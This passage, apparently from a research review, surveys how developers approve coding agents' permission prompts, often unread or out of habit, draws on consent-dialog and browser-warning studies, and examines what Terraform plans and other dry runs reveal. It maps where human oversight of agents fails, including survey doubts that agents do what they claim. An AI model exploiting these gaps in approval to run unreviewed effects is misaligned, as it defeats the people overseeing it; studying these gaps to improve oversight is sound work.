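One particular practice did go with more careful approval. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action unread:

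- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal or proprietary data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives the developer something concrete to check. But a diff of the code doesn't show what a shell command will do, so developers who review diffs may simply be more careful. The survey data can't separate these explanations, and only six of the 76 tested pairs of review practice and action type showed a significant link. One of those six links was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to approve requests to read secrets without reading the requests first.

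Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported often approving something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they click through. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions unread more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations in a single survey, but they give little reason to expect that telling people about the dangers would make them review actions more carefully.

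### What practitioners understand of the actions they approve

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they didn't. The 18 people interviewed were less sure, and almost half described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". An interview gives people more chance to discover the limits of what they know.

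That remark explains much of the survey result. Practitioners build their understanding from what they can see, which is mostly what the agent has already done. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its logs or displayed reasoning. Someone who does this can honestly claim to understand the agent, but that understanding comes after the command has run, and they have to judge the permission prompt before it runs. In addition, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about whether agents were really doing what they claimed.

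Without fully understanding a command's effects, practitioners rely on rough signs of risk. They said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they hadn't expected (63.6%). Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow actions that only read. These rules work when the command's wording matches its effect, but `make clean` can delete the source code and `npm run analyze` can start an upload without either name suggesting it.

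People also pay less attention to the signs as requests repeat. A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring". Another said that, facing a three-hour deadline, they had the agent generate the code, read none of it, and shipped it once it passed a test.

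People's sense of control is not good evidence that they have it. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among the people who had set no rules and decided on every action. Yet the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much control they said they had.

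### Where developers direct their attention instead

Developers do oversee their agents, but mostly before or after the moment of approving a command. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they work with coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, broke it into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. Afterwards they compared versions of the code, ran tests and asked for corrections. One read and approved every line of code meant for serious use, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

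The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents work, and when they did, they usually glanced at the log to see whether it looked right. The researchers suspect this is partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check at the end. Those who noticed a problem midway found it hard to get the agent back on track. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

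The later surveys report more supervision during the work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped their agents when necessary, and 57% of Wu, Wermke and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed since Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews in the summer of 2025, but survey respondents may also tick a box for something they seldom do, whereas an interviewer can ask what they did last time.

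When developers step in, they are mostly correcting the agent's work. The most common reasons in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. This fits the usage figures for Claude Code, where people reject plans far more often than commands. Developers care whether the agent is building the right thing, and a plan shows this more directly than a line of shell script does.

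Checking the plan and the finished code won't reveal every effect of a command. If a command sends a password to an outside server or deletes a folder that the project doesn't track, the plan may not mention it and the code may still look correct. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. The permission prompt may be a person's only chance to stop effects that the plan and code don't show.

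## What have studies of permission and consent dialogs found?

People answered permission requests from installers, phones, browsers and websites for years before coding agents existed, and researchers have studied those requests, sometimes in very large experiments. Most participants were not programmers, and the requests they judged were simpler than shell commands. But several studies measured attention, understanding and choice separately, which makes it easier to see at which step an approval goes wrong.

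### Accepting out of habit

*Trained to accept* (2010), a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, tested how a dialog's wording and look affect consent. The researchers tried twelve versions of a typical consent dialog, in a 2 × 2 × 3 design, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Contrary to what findings in social psychology would have suggested, people were less likely to consent when the request was polite or when the button labels made clear that the decision was voluntary.

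Böhme and Köpsell attribute the result to habit. Installers commonly make people accept a licence agreement before they can use a program, so people learn that accepting is the only useful answer. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more often users accepted it blindly. A polite request looks less like a licence agreement, which may make some people stop and think, and some of them then refuse. The researchers looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. These signs are indirect, since someone who already knows what they want can also answer quickly. Still, these people had chosen to use a privacy tool, so one might have expected them to be more careful than most.

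In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied a request that people had more reason to read. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as reading the user's contacts, just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Of 308 Android users who answered an online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may overstate their caution in a survey, so the researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten had never noticed the list.

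The two methods gave similar results, though with only 24 people the second figure could plausibly be anything from 5% to 37%. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

### Reading without understanding

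The online survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Only 8 of 302 people (2.6%) got all three questions right. Overall, 21% of answers were correct, while 53% contained at least one correct option. Many people therefore roughly understood a permission but misjudged what it covered. For example, the permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty-two per cent of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as knew that it let the app make calls (35%).

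People who said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app answered only 30% of the questions correctly, and the others answered 19%. Reading the list more often would not have helped much.

One question, about what an app could do with the permission labelled "Take pictures", turned out to be impossible to answer correctly from the text. That permission doesn't cover the phone's photo library, but Felt and colleagues later discovered that any Android app could view and edit the library without permission. The correct answer therefore included seeing and deleting other apps' photos.

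Android later began to request sensitive permissions one at a time, while the app was running, but many requests still puzzled users. In *An (Un)Necessary Evil* (2022), Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues asked a representative sample of 400 UK adults about 48 permissions used by eight popular apps. For each permission requested by an app they used, participants said whether they understood why the app needed it and, if so, whether it was relevant to how they used the app. The average participant was unsure 56% of the time. Nearly everyone understood why Google Maps wanted their location (98%), but few understood why it wanted their contacts (17%). The survey measured whether people felt they understood, so actual understanding may have been worse. Most people know what contacts are, but they had trouble connecting the request with anything they wanted the app to do. An approver has the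 same trouble when an agent proposes a readable command for no obvious reason.

### Warnings that people heed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software or phishing (fake sites that trick people into giving up information such as passwords). They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70.2% of Chrome's. The study contradicted a belief that many security researchers had formed from results like those above, that ordinary users ignore warnings whatever they contain.

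Warnings about malicious sites are nearly always right, but connection warnings often appear because a website's owner has set something up incorrectly, so ignoring one isn't necessarily a mistake. That may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of warning, but it doesn't explain why Chrome's users ignored connection warnings twice as often as Firefox's. One difference was that Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Firefox also remembered the user's decision for each site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit.

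Earlier laboratory studies had usually found that people behaved less cautiously, perhaps partly because they were in a laboratory. In one study that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. These results give some reason to think that developers would protect their own projects better than Anthropic's testers protected an environment built for a study, although more than a third of the participants whose own bank accounts were at stake still clicked through.

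In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then tried to write a connection warning for Chrome that people would understand. (SSL encrypts the connection between a browser and a website.) They removed the technical terms, cut the text to one short sentence under a heading, and named things an attacker might steal, such as passwords or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the unsafe one, a plain grey link, behind another link marked "Advanced".

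In 7,537 responses to short surveys, people shown the new text were slightly better at identifying where the threat came from, but comprehension remained low for every warning tested, including those of other browsers. Behaviour changed much more. After Google released the new design, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

For a browser this was a success, since turning back from a harmless site usually does little harm. For command approval it would be only a partial success. The ratio r from the previous section is the approval rate for harmful commands divided by the rate for harmless ones. If a sterner prompt halved both rates, from 86.4% to 43.2% for harmful commands and from 97% to 48.5% for harmless ones, r would still be 0.89. People would stop more harmful commands, but an approval would be no better a sign of safety than before. To lower r, a prompt has to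 help people tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

### What repetition does to attention

Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. In 2018, Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues published two experiments that tracked this habituation over time. In one, participants viewed security warnings daily for a working week while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Their attention declined as the warnings repeated and recovered only partly between days. In the other, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and heeded the permission warnings less and less. In both experiments, the decline was slower when the warning's appearance kept changing.

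Another approach is to make people do something before they can answer. In experiments by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, some installation dialogs required the user to type out part of the important text, such as the name of the program's publisher. Felt and colleagues report that small hurdles like this improved people's decisions about what to install. In browsers, hiding the unsafe option behind extra steps has raised the share of people who turn back by 2% to 15%. Felt and colleagues suggest that the effort puts people off, that a hidden option looks like one the browser doesn't recommend, and that people look at the warning a little longer.

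Only the extra time spent looking would help someone judge an unfamiliar request, and then only if the screen shows the information they need. Typing a publisher's name is useful when the name is suspicious, but typing `make clean` would make an approver notice every letter of the command without showing them what the Makefile does.

### Showing people their own photos

*On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (Harbach, 2014) describes an early attempt to add the missing information. Harbach and three colleagues built a version of Android's permission dialog that showed people examples of the data an app could reach. Where the standard dialog named a permission to modify storage, the new one displayed a different photo from the user's phone every 1.5 seconds and explained that the app could delete the photos. For contacts it showed three people from the address book, and for location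 a satellite map of where the user was. There was no comparable data to show for internet access, so the dialog only described how an app could abuse it.

Harbach first tested the dialog in a laboratory with 36 people, who used a mock-up of the app store on their own phones. For each of six tasks, such as finding a weather app, they could install one of two suitable apps or neither. One app in each pair requested more permissions. Half the participants saw the standard dialog and half saw one that showed their own data. In a later online study, 332 people made the same choices for an imaginary friend and saw invented photos and contacts.

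Harbach reports the results task by task. Averaged over the six tasks, they look like this:

| | Lab, standard dialog | Lab, own data | Online, standard dialog | Online, John's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the app with fewer permissions | 56.5% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Chose the app with more permissions | 39.8% | 26.9% | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Chose neither | 3.7% | 26.9% | 7.4% | 21.2% |

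In the online study, people became less willing to install the apps that requested more permissions, but were as willing as before to install the others. In the laboratory, the apps that requested more lost about a third of their users, and the others lost about a fifth. If the apps that requested more stand in for harmful proposals, the ratio r falls from 1.01 to 0.69 online and from 0.70 to 0.58 in the laboratory. The comparison is loose, because none of the apps was known to be malicious and anyone who chose one app of a pair rejected the other. The laboratory groups also had only 18 people each, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the six tasks, compared with five of six online.

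Some participants weighed the request against the app's purpose. The less demanding weather app requested the phone's location, and 71% of the online participants who saw the new dialog still installed it, compared with 76% of those who saw the old one. One participant explained, "The only permission it needed was my location. That makes sense."

Laboratory participants also spent longer on the permission screen with the new dialog, but the median time rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds. Some of them had used Android for months without realising how much an app could access. One was surprised that an app could "see or even delete all these things". Others said they had nothing to hide, or that they trusted Google to keep bad apps out of the store.

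Fear may account for part of the effect. In the online study, 57 of the 175 people who saw the new dialog gave the highest possible rating for how afraid it made them that John would lose personal data, compared with 13 of the 157 who saw the standard dialog. The most frightened people spent about five seconds longer on the permissions whichever dialog they saw. Harbach concedes that most apps are unlikely to delete anyone's photos, and that people may stop reacting to drastic examples if the harm never happens.

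The experiments also changed several things at once. The new dialog had different wording and slightly larger headings, and everyone was seeing it for the first time. Harbach hoped the changing photos would slow habituation but didn't test this over a longer period. The idea fits what Vance, Anderson and colleagues later found about varied warnings. An earlier experiment by Serge Egelman showed people details from their own Facebook profiles when another website requested access to that information, but this made no difference. Harbach suggests this was because those people had already given it to at least one online service. Showing people their personal data may only get their attention when they feel they still have something to lose by sharing it.

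Harbach's dialog showed users what an app could reach, but not what it would do. In the notation used earlier, it showed part of the state, s, but nothing about the code, k. An honest photo editor and a program that steals photos would have produced the same screen. Harbach considered it too difficult to determine automatically what each app did. Similarly, a list of the files in `src` would show an approver what a command could destroy, but not whether this `make clean` would delete any of them.

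### Explanations from whoever is asking

On current versions of Android, developers decide when an app requests a permission and whether it explains why. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested both choices on 473 people, using interactive mock-ups of 30 apps. Each participant tried four apps. The request appeared either when the app opened or when it needed the permission, with or without a sentence giving the purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops.

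People granted 74% of permission requests made at the start without an explanation, and 92% of those made when the permission was needed with an explanation. The explanation made more difference than the timing. It also made people feel better informed, especially at the start, when they had little other information.

But feeling informed did not reliably mean that participants had taken in the explanation. When the researchers asked them what it had said, only 49% of the answers were correct. And 37% of participants thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system, when it came from the app's developer.

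Elbitar and colleagues used only plausible explanations, which they checked against what each app did, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a false one, or whether a good explanation would help them refuse a bad request. It does show that a sentence from the requester increases approvals. The agent's description in the Claude Code prompt, "Run the test suite", is such a sentence, and an approver could easily assume the harness has checked it.

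### How the layout steers the answer

Cookie banners give the clearest evidence that people's answers depend on how a dialog presents the options. Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to track the visitor, and European law requires consent for most cookies. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Utz and colleagues, reports three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one, visitors could use checkboxes to choose which categories of cookies or which companies to allow. About 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

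Visitors responded to 37.1% of banners in the bottom left corner but 2.9% of bars across the top of the page, probably because a box in the corner covered the text they were trying to read. Most visitors stayed on the site for less than ten seconds, so many may never have considered whether to consent. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked the banner said they did so because it annoyed them.

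In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied people's cookie choices across thousands of websites. Participants installed a browser extension that replaced cookie banners with one of six randomly chosen designs. The extension then applied their choices where it could. When all the options were equally easy to reach, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time during ordinary browsing. Hiding the option to reject them behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4%, and by 17.8% on websites the researchers had told people to visit. Listing "accept" first raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%.

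Emphasis had a larger effect in the German experiments. When visitors could only accept or ignore the banner, changing "Accept" from a text link to a highlighted button raised acceptance on mobile phones from 39.2% to 50.8%. But the button may simply have made the banner easier to dismiss. Together, the two studies suggest that the effort an answer requires affects people's choices more than the colour of its button does.

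Many people also misunderstood what their answer meant. In Farronato and colleagues' study, the most common response was to accept all cookies, and the second most common was to close the banner without choosing. Just over half of participants (52.2%) believed closing the banner rejected the cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. A developer who doesn't realise that "don't ask again" saves a rule makes a similar mistake.

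The researchers also varied how often the banners appeared. Half of the participants saw one at most every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, but the difference had no significant effect on their choices. This doesn't fit easily with the research on habituation. Perhaps people who have been closing cookie banners for years can't become much more used to them in a week. Most people may also have a settled view on cookies and not need to think about each banner. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser's settings would benefit people much more than any redesign of the banner, mainly because it would save them the seven seconds or so that each banner takes.

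### What carries over to agent prompts

The findings about repetition probably apply more strongly to coding agents. People install a new app now and then, but a coding agent can request approval several times in a few minutes, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Farronato and colleagues propose replacing many small decisions about cookies with one large one, and a developer does something similar by saving a rule or relying on a sandbox. But accepting cookies has much the same consequences on most websites, whereas the effects of a command covered by a saved rule can change.

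Developers should understand commands far better than the average phone owner understood Android's permissions, but it is less clear that they will pay more attention. Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled people ignored browser warnings more often than other users, though they inferred skill from the use of early test versions of the browsers. Some of these people may have correctly recognised false alarms and others may have been overconfident, but the data can't distinguish between them.

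Permissions also come from a fixed list. Android 2.2 defined 134 of them, and each meant the same thing in every app, so a determined user could have learned the ones that mattered. An approver can't learn commands this way, because they are unlimited in number and their effects vary from project to project. Clearer labels would therefore solve less of the problem for commands than for permissions. The changing text might slow habituation, but the prompts may still look alike because the frame around the text stays the same.

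A dialog's designer may also prefer one of the answers. Browser makers want people to leave dangerous sites, and can safely make that button bright blue because leaving rarely does serious harm. Many websites earn money when visitors accept cookies, and more than half of the 1,000 banners that Utz and colleagues examined steered people towards accepting. A company that sells a coding agent suffers if the agent destroys a customer's work, but frequent interruptions make the product slower and more irritating. The company also can't recommend refusal every time, because most commands are harmless and the user wants the task done.

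Three of the four options in the Claude Code prompt described earlier approve the command, and two of those three also reduce the number of future prompts. Many developers presumably welcome this. Moving or hiding a single option changed people's answers about cookies, but there is no evidence that the layout of the Claude Code prompt makes developers approve more than they otherwise would. It would be worth testing whether similar changes affect their answers about commands.

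## What does a Terraform plan tell the person who approves it?

Harbach's permission dialog showed people which photos an app could delete, but not whether it would delete any. Engineers who manage cloud services with Terraform can get a more specific preview. Before Terraform changes anything, it can print a plan that lists the objects it will create, change or destroy.

Cloud infrastructure is the servers, databases and networks that an organisation rents from a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. An engineer can set these up by hand on the company's website, or with Terraform, a tool from the software company HashiCorp. To use Terraform, the engineer writes a configuration, a set of text files describing what should exist, and Terraform makes the cloud match it. Plug-ins translate the configuration into requests that each cloud accepts.

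### From a description to a list of changes

Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the objects it manages and their settings. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) treats the configuration, the state file and the live cloud as three representations of the same infrastructure, and they can disagree. Suppose the configuration asks for three servers and the state file lists three, but a colleague has deleted one through the website. Typing `terraform plan` then sets off the steps that HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes:

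1. Terraform reads the configuration, which asks for three servers.
2. It looks up every object in the state file in the live cloud, finds only two servers and refreshes its record.
3. It compares the configuration with the refreshed record.
4. It lists the actions that would remove the difference, which here means creating one server.

In the list, `+` marks an object that Terraform will create, `~` marks one that it will change in place, and `-` marks one that it will destroy. `-/+` marks an object that Terraform will replace by destroying it and then creating a new one. `terraform apply` carries out the changes.

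In the notation used earlier, c is `terraform apply`, k is the configuration and plug-ins, and s is the state file and the live cloud. Terraform reads k and s for the approver and prints a large part of E.

### A one-line edit that replaces a database

A shop keeps its orders on a PostgreSQL database server in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and manages the server with Terraform. The developer asks an agent to give the administrator account a less obvious name, and the agent proposes this edit:

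```
- administrator_login = "psqladmin"
+ administrator_login = "shopkeeper7"
```

This looks like a simple renaming, but it isn't one. The plug-in's documentation, which the rival tool Pulumi reproduces for its own users, warns that changing this setting "forces a new PostgreSQL Flexible Server to be created". A shortened plan would look like this:

```
  # azurerm_postgresql_flexible_server.orders must be replaced
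-/+ resource "azurerm_postgresql_flexible_server" "orders" {
      ~ administrator_login = "psqladmin" -> "shopkeeper7" # forces replacement
      ~ id                  = "/subscriptions/..." -> (known after apply)
        name                = "shop-orders"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The diff shows exactly how the file will change, but not that the change will delete the server. The command shows even less, because `terraform apply` has the same text whether it will correct a label or delete a database, just as `make clean` doesn't show what the Makefile will do. The plan shows which server Terraform will replace and which line causes the replacement. The approver doesn't have to know the rule about administrator names, because the plug-in has already applied it.

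Sometimes a plan shows a replacement that no edit caused, which an approver who reviewed only edits would miss. For one type of database cluster, AWS uses three zones (separate groups of data centres) even when the configuration names fewer. According to the documentation that OpenFabr reproduces, the next run of Terraform then shows a difference that requires recreating the cluster.

The approver still has to read the plan closely, because its summary line doesn't identify what is being replaced. It counts replacing the orders server as one addition and one destruction, and HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows the same summary line for replacing a randomly generated name. But the tutorial also shows that Terraform can output a plan as structured data, in which a replacement appears as "delete" followed by "create". A harness could use this data to put any database deletion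 at the top of the permission prompt, or to block it by rule, so that the approver doesn't have to find it among two hundred other lines.

### What a saved plan guarantees

A plan is a sound basis for approval only if Terraform then does what the plan lists. If someone runs `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, Terraform computes a second plan, which may differ from the first if the configuration or the cloud has changed in between. Normally it prints the new plan and waits for a "yes", but HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents an `-auto-approve` option that skips this confirmation. Agents often run commands where nobody can type an answer, so they have a reason to use this option. Terraform may then carry out a plan that differs from the one the approver read.

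Saving the plan closes most of this gap. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` writes the plan to a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries out the actions in that file without recomputing them. The apply command doesn't ask for confirmation, because Terraform treats passing the file as the approval. The file also contains a copy of the configuration, and Terraform rejects the file if the plug-in versions have changed. Satish B (2026) reported this error in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions*. A saved plan is therefore a strong example of binding, since it fixes much of k as well as the list of actions.

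Terraform also checks whether its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was created. The forum user apparentlymart explained the check in a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Each series of state records has a fixed identifier, the lineage, and each new record in the series gets a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the lineage and serial number of the record it was based on. If either differs from the latest record when someone applies the plan, Terraform rejects the plan.

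This check is sometimes too strict. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change, for example when someone has only added an existing object to Terraform's record. The check can also be too lax, because it compares state records and doesn't look at the live cloud. If a colleague changes a server through the website at five past twelve, the state file stays the same and Terraform still accepts the plan from noon. The check also misses new data, so if the shop takes two hundred orders between the plan and the apply, the approved replacement will delete those too.

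Someone who approves the command `terraform apply tfplan` has approved only a file name, and the plan in that file could change before the command runs, just as the contents of `deploy.sh` could. To ensure that only the approved plan runs, the harness would have to record a fingerprint of the file when it displays the plan and check that the file still matches just before execution. It should also keep a readable copy of the plan, since one user reported in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* that Terraform refused to display a saved plan once they had started to apply it.

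Terraform can also stop partway through an apply if a result doesn't match the plan. In the GitHub issue *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, a user removed one worker machine, which changed a file's contents after the plan, and the apply failed. Stopping is better than making changes nobody approved, but it can leave the work half done.

The guarantee also depends on Terraform itself working correctly. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes a fault in two versions of Terraform that made some runs report success without making the planned changes. Those runs also emptied the state file, so Terraform lost track of all the infrastructure it managed.

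### What the plan leaves out

Terraform can't show a value that the cloud provider assigns later, so it prints "known after apply". Often this hardly matters, as with a new server's identifier. It matters more when the unknown value is a set of access rules that Terraform assembles during the apply, because the approver can't see who will get access.

Terraform also hides values that the configuration marks as sensitive. In HashiCorp's tutorial, a change to a hidden value forces a replacement, so the reader sees that a secret has changed but not its new value. Hiding the secret on screen is sensible, but the saved plan file contains it in plain text. Creating a preview can therefore expose the secret to any agent that can read the file.

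The plan also omits the data inside an object. The plan for the shop lists the server's settings but none of its orders, and a plan to replace an empty test server would be almost the same, with a different name. The plan also contains no explanation of what will happen to the backups. The sample database in HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances* sets `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which means that AWS won't make a last backup when Terraform deletes the database. A plan to delete it would list this setting among many others, but the approver would have to know what it means.

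A configuration can include scripts that run during an apply, for instance to install software on a new server. The plan doesn't show what these scripts will do, because Terraform can't predict it. A plan can also include an action such as calling a Lambda function, a piece of code stored in AWS. The plan identifies the function but doesn't show its code, just as the command `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what is in `setup.py`.

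All of this assumes that Terraform has an accurate record. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it already exists. Limited credentials can have a similar effect, because some clouds return "not found" when an account lacks permission to read an object. HashiCorp warns that Terraform may then plan to create the object again. Users can also turn off the refresh step to save time, and the plan then ignores changes made outside Terraform. Even with the refresh on, versions since 1.2 show such changes only if they relate to something Terraform proposes to modify, according to IBM. Other parts of the infrastructure may therefore have changed without the approver seeing it in the plan.

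A plan doesn't show effects on people. Replacing the orders server will take the shop offline, but the plan doesn't show this or how long the outage will last. The approver can also easily overlook an object that the user wanted but the configuration lacks, because the plan doesn't list it. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) classified mistakes in Terraform code written by language models. It recorded 12 errors where the code left out a necessary resource and 6 where it used the right resources but configured them wrongly.

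### Plans that pass and then fail

Terraform can produce a plan that fails when it is applied. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem on Azure, which requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Terraform will plan a machine in one region with a card in another, because it mostly checks the form of the configuration.

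The researchers built a tool, Zodiac, that looked for such rules in public Terraform projects. To test a suspected rule, it deployed a small configuration that obeyed the rule and a similar one that broke it. Zodiac accepted the rule only if the first deployment succeeded and the second failed. This confirmed 510 rules covering 52 popular types of Azure object. The configurations that broke them failed at these stages:

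| Stage of the apply | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The plug-in checks the settings before it sends a request | 9.00% |
| Terraform compares its record with the cloud and finds a conflict | 5.84% |
| Terraform asks the cloud to create the object | 74.94% |
| Terraform waits for the cloud to finish | 7.79% |
| Nothing fails visibly, but the result is inconsistent | 2.43% |

All five stages come after approval. In these tests, even the plug-in's own checks ran during deployment, when Terraform might already have created other objects. The percentages show where failures appeared in test cases designed to fail, so they don't imply that three quarters of real plans fail.

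To gauge how common the problem is, Qiu and colleagues applied the rules to about 4,200 public projects that Terraform could turn into plans. They found violations in 85, or 2.0%. The true share could be higher, since Zodiac covered only some of Azure's rules, or lower among professionals, since public projects include abandoned exercises. But experts make these mistakes too. Four usage examples in the Azure plug-in's own documentation broke the rules, and its developers fixed them after the researchers reported them.

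Failing to create an entirely new object is mostly a nuisance. Failure during a replacement is worse, because Terraform normally destroys the old object first. If Azure rejects the new orders server, the shop is left without one, even though the approver agreed to a plan that ended with a server in place. Repairs can also affect other objects. Qiu and colleagues estimate that fixing one violation could require recreating up to about seven types of object on average, and that creating a single object can take hours in the worst case.

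Agents don't necessarily make the same mistakes as people. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) reports that when configurations by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 failed Terraform's validation, the main cause was a reference to an object that the configuration didn't define. Terraform catches this kind of error before anyone sees a plan. Other mistakes pass automatic checks of the code. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of an out-of-date identifier for a server's disk image, which fails only when the cloud tries to create the server.

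Terraform can also compute the wrong list of changes. Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines*, describe faults in such tools that can omit an object, do things in the wrong order or remove something important while the deployment appears to succeed. Their testing method covered 98 statements in Terraform's code that its existing tests had missed. They don't estimate how often such faults affect users, but incorrect input to a plan is probably a much more common problem than errors in how Terraform computes it.

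### How other dry runs compare

Several other tools can preview what they would do. These previews differ in whether they read the live state, whether they use the same mechanism as a real run, whether the later run must match the preview, and whether the preview itself can change anything.

| Preview | Reads live state? | Uses the real engine? | Binding? | Can it have side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
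| Terraform saved plan | Yes, for objects in its record | Yes, but sends no changes | Yes, for the listed actions | Yes, if the configuration runs a program to fetch data |
| Kubernetes client dry run | Little or none | No | No | None on the cluster |
| Kubernetes server dry run | Yes | Yes, except that it saves nothing | No | Only if an add-on misbehaves |
| CloudFormation change set | Optional | Partly | Yes, for the submitted template | Yes, if the template runs code |
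| Ansible check mode | Yes | Yes, where a module supports it | No | Yes, from tasks exempted from check mode |
| rsync dry run | Yes | Yes, but copies and deletes nothing | No | Practically none |
| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | Usually | Only in commands that support it | No | Yes, from code that ignores it |

Even a simple dry run can be useful, as `rsync` shows. `rsync -a --delete site/ server:/var/www/` makes a folder on a web server match a local one, deleting any files that exist only on the server. If customers have uploaded photos there, an approver can't tell from the command that it will delete them. With `-n` added, and `-v` to print the details, `rsync` compares the two folders and lists each photo it would delete. But the real run isn't limited to that list, and will also delete any photos uploaded after the dry run.

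Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers two kinds of dry run. The client version mostly prints the request that the user's computer would send. The server version sends the request to the cluster, which checks it and fills in missing settings as it would for a real change, but doesn't save the result. This can catch violations of the cluster's rules that the client version misses. But the server version requires the same permissions as the real change, so anyone who lets an agent run it also gives the agent permission to make that change. Terraform can usually make a plan with a read-only account, which is safer for an agent.

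CloudFormation is AWS's equivalent of Terraform, and its preview is called a change set. By default, a change set compares the new template with the previous one and doesn't check whether someone has altered the live objects, although AWS now offers a version that does. The preview is valuable because small edits can do a lot of damage here too. A database restored from a backup needs a line in the template that identifies the backup, and AWS warns that if a later update omits the line, CloudFormation creates an empty database and deletes the original. The line looks unnecessary once the database is running, so an agent could easily remove it while tidying up. A change set should show that the database will be replaced, but the approver would still have to realise that the new one will be empty.

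Ansible, which sets up software on existing machines, can preview changes in check mode, but the preview can be unreliable when one task depends on another. Suppose the first task installs a web server and the second edits its settings file. Check mode doesn't install anything, so the settings file doesn't exist, and the second task may fail or give a misleading report. Terraform avoids part of this problem by marking values as unknown when they won't be set until the changes are made. Running both tasks on a copy of the machine would create the missing file.

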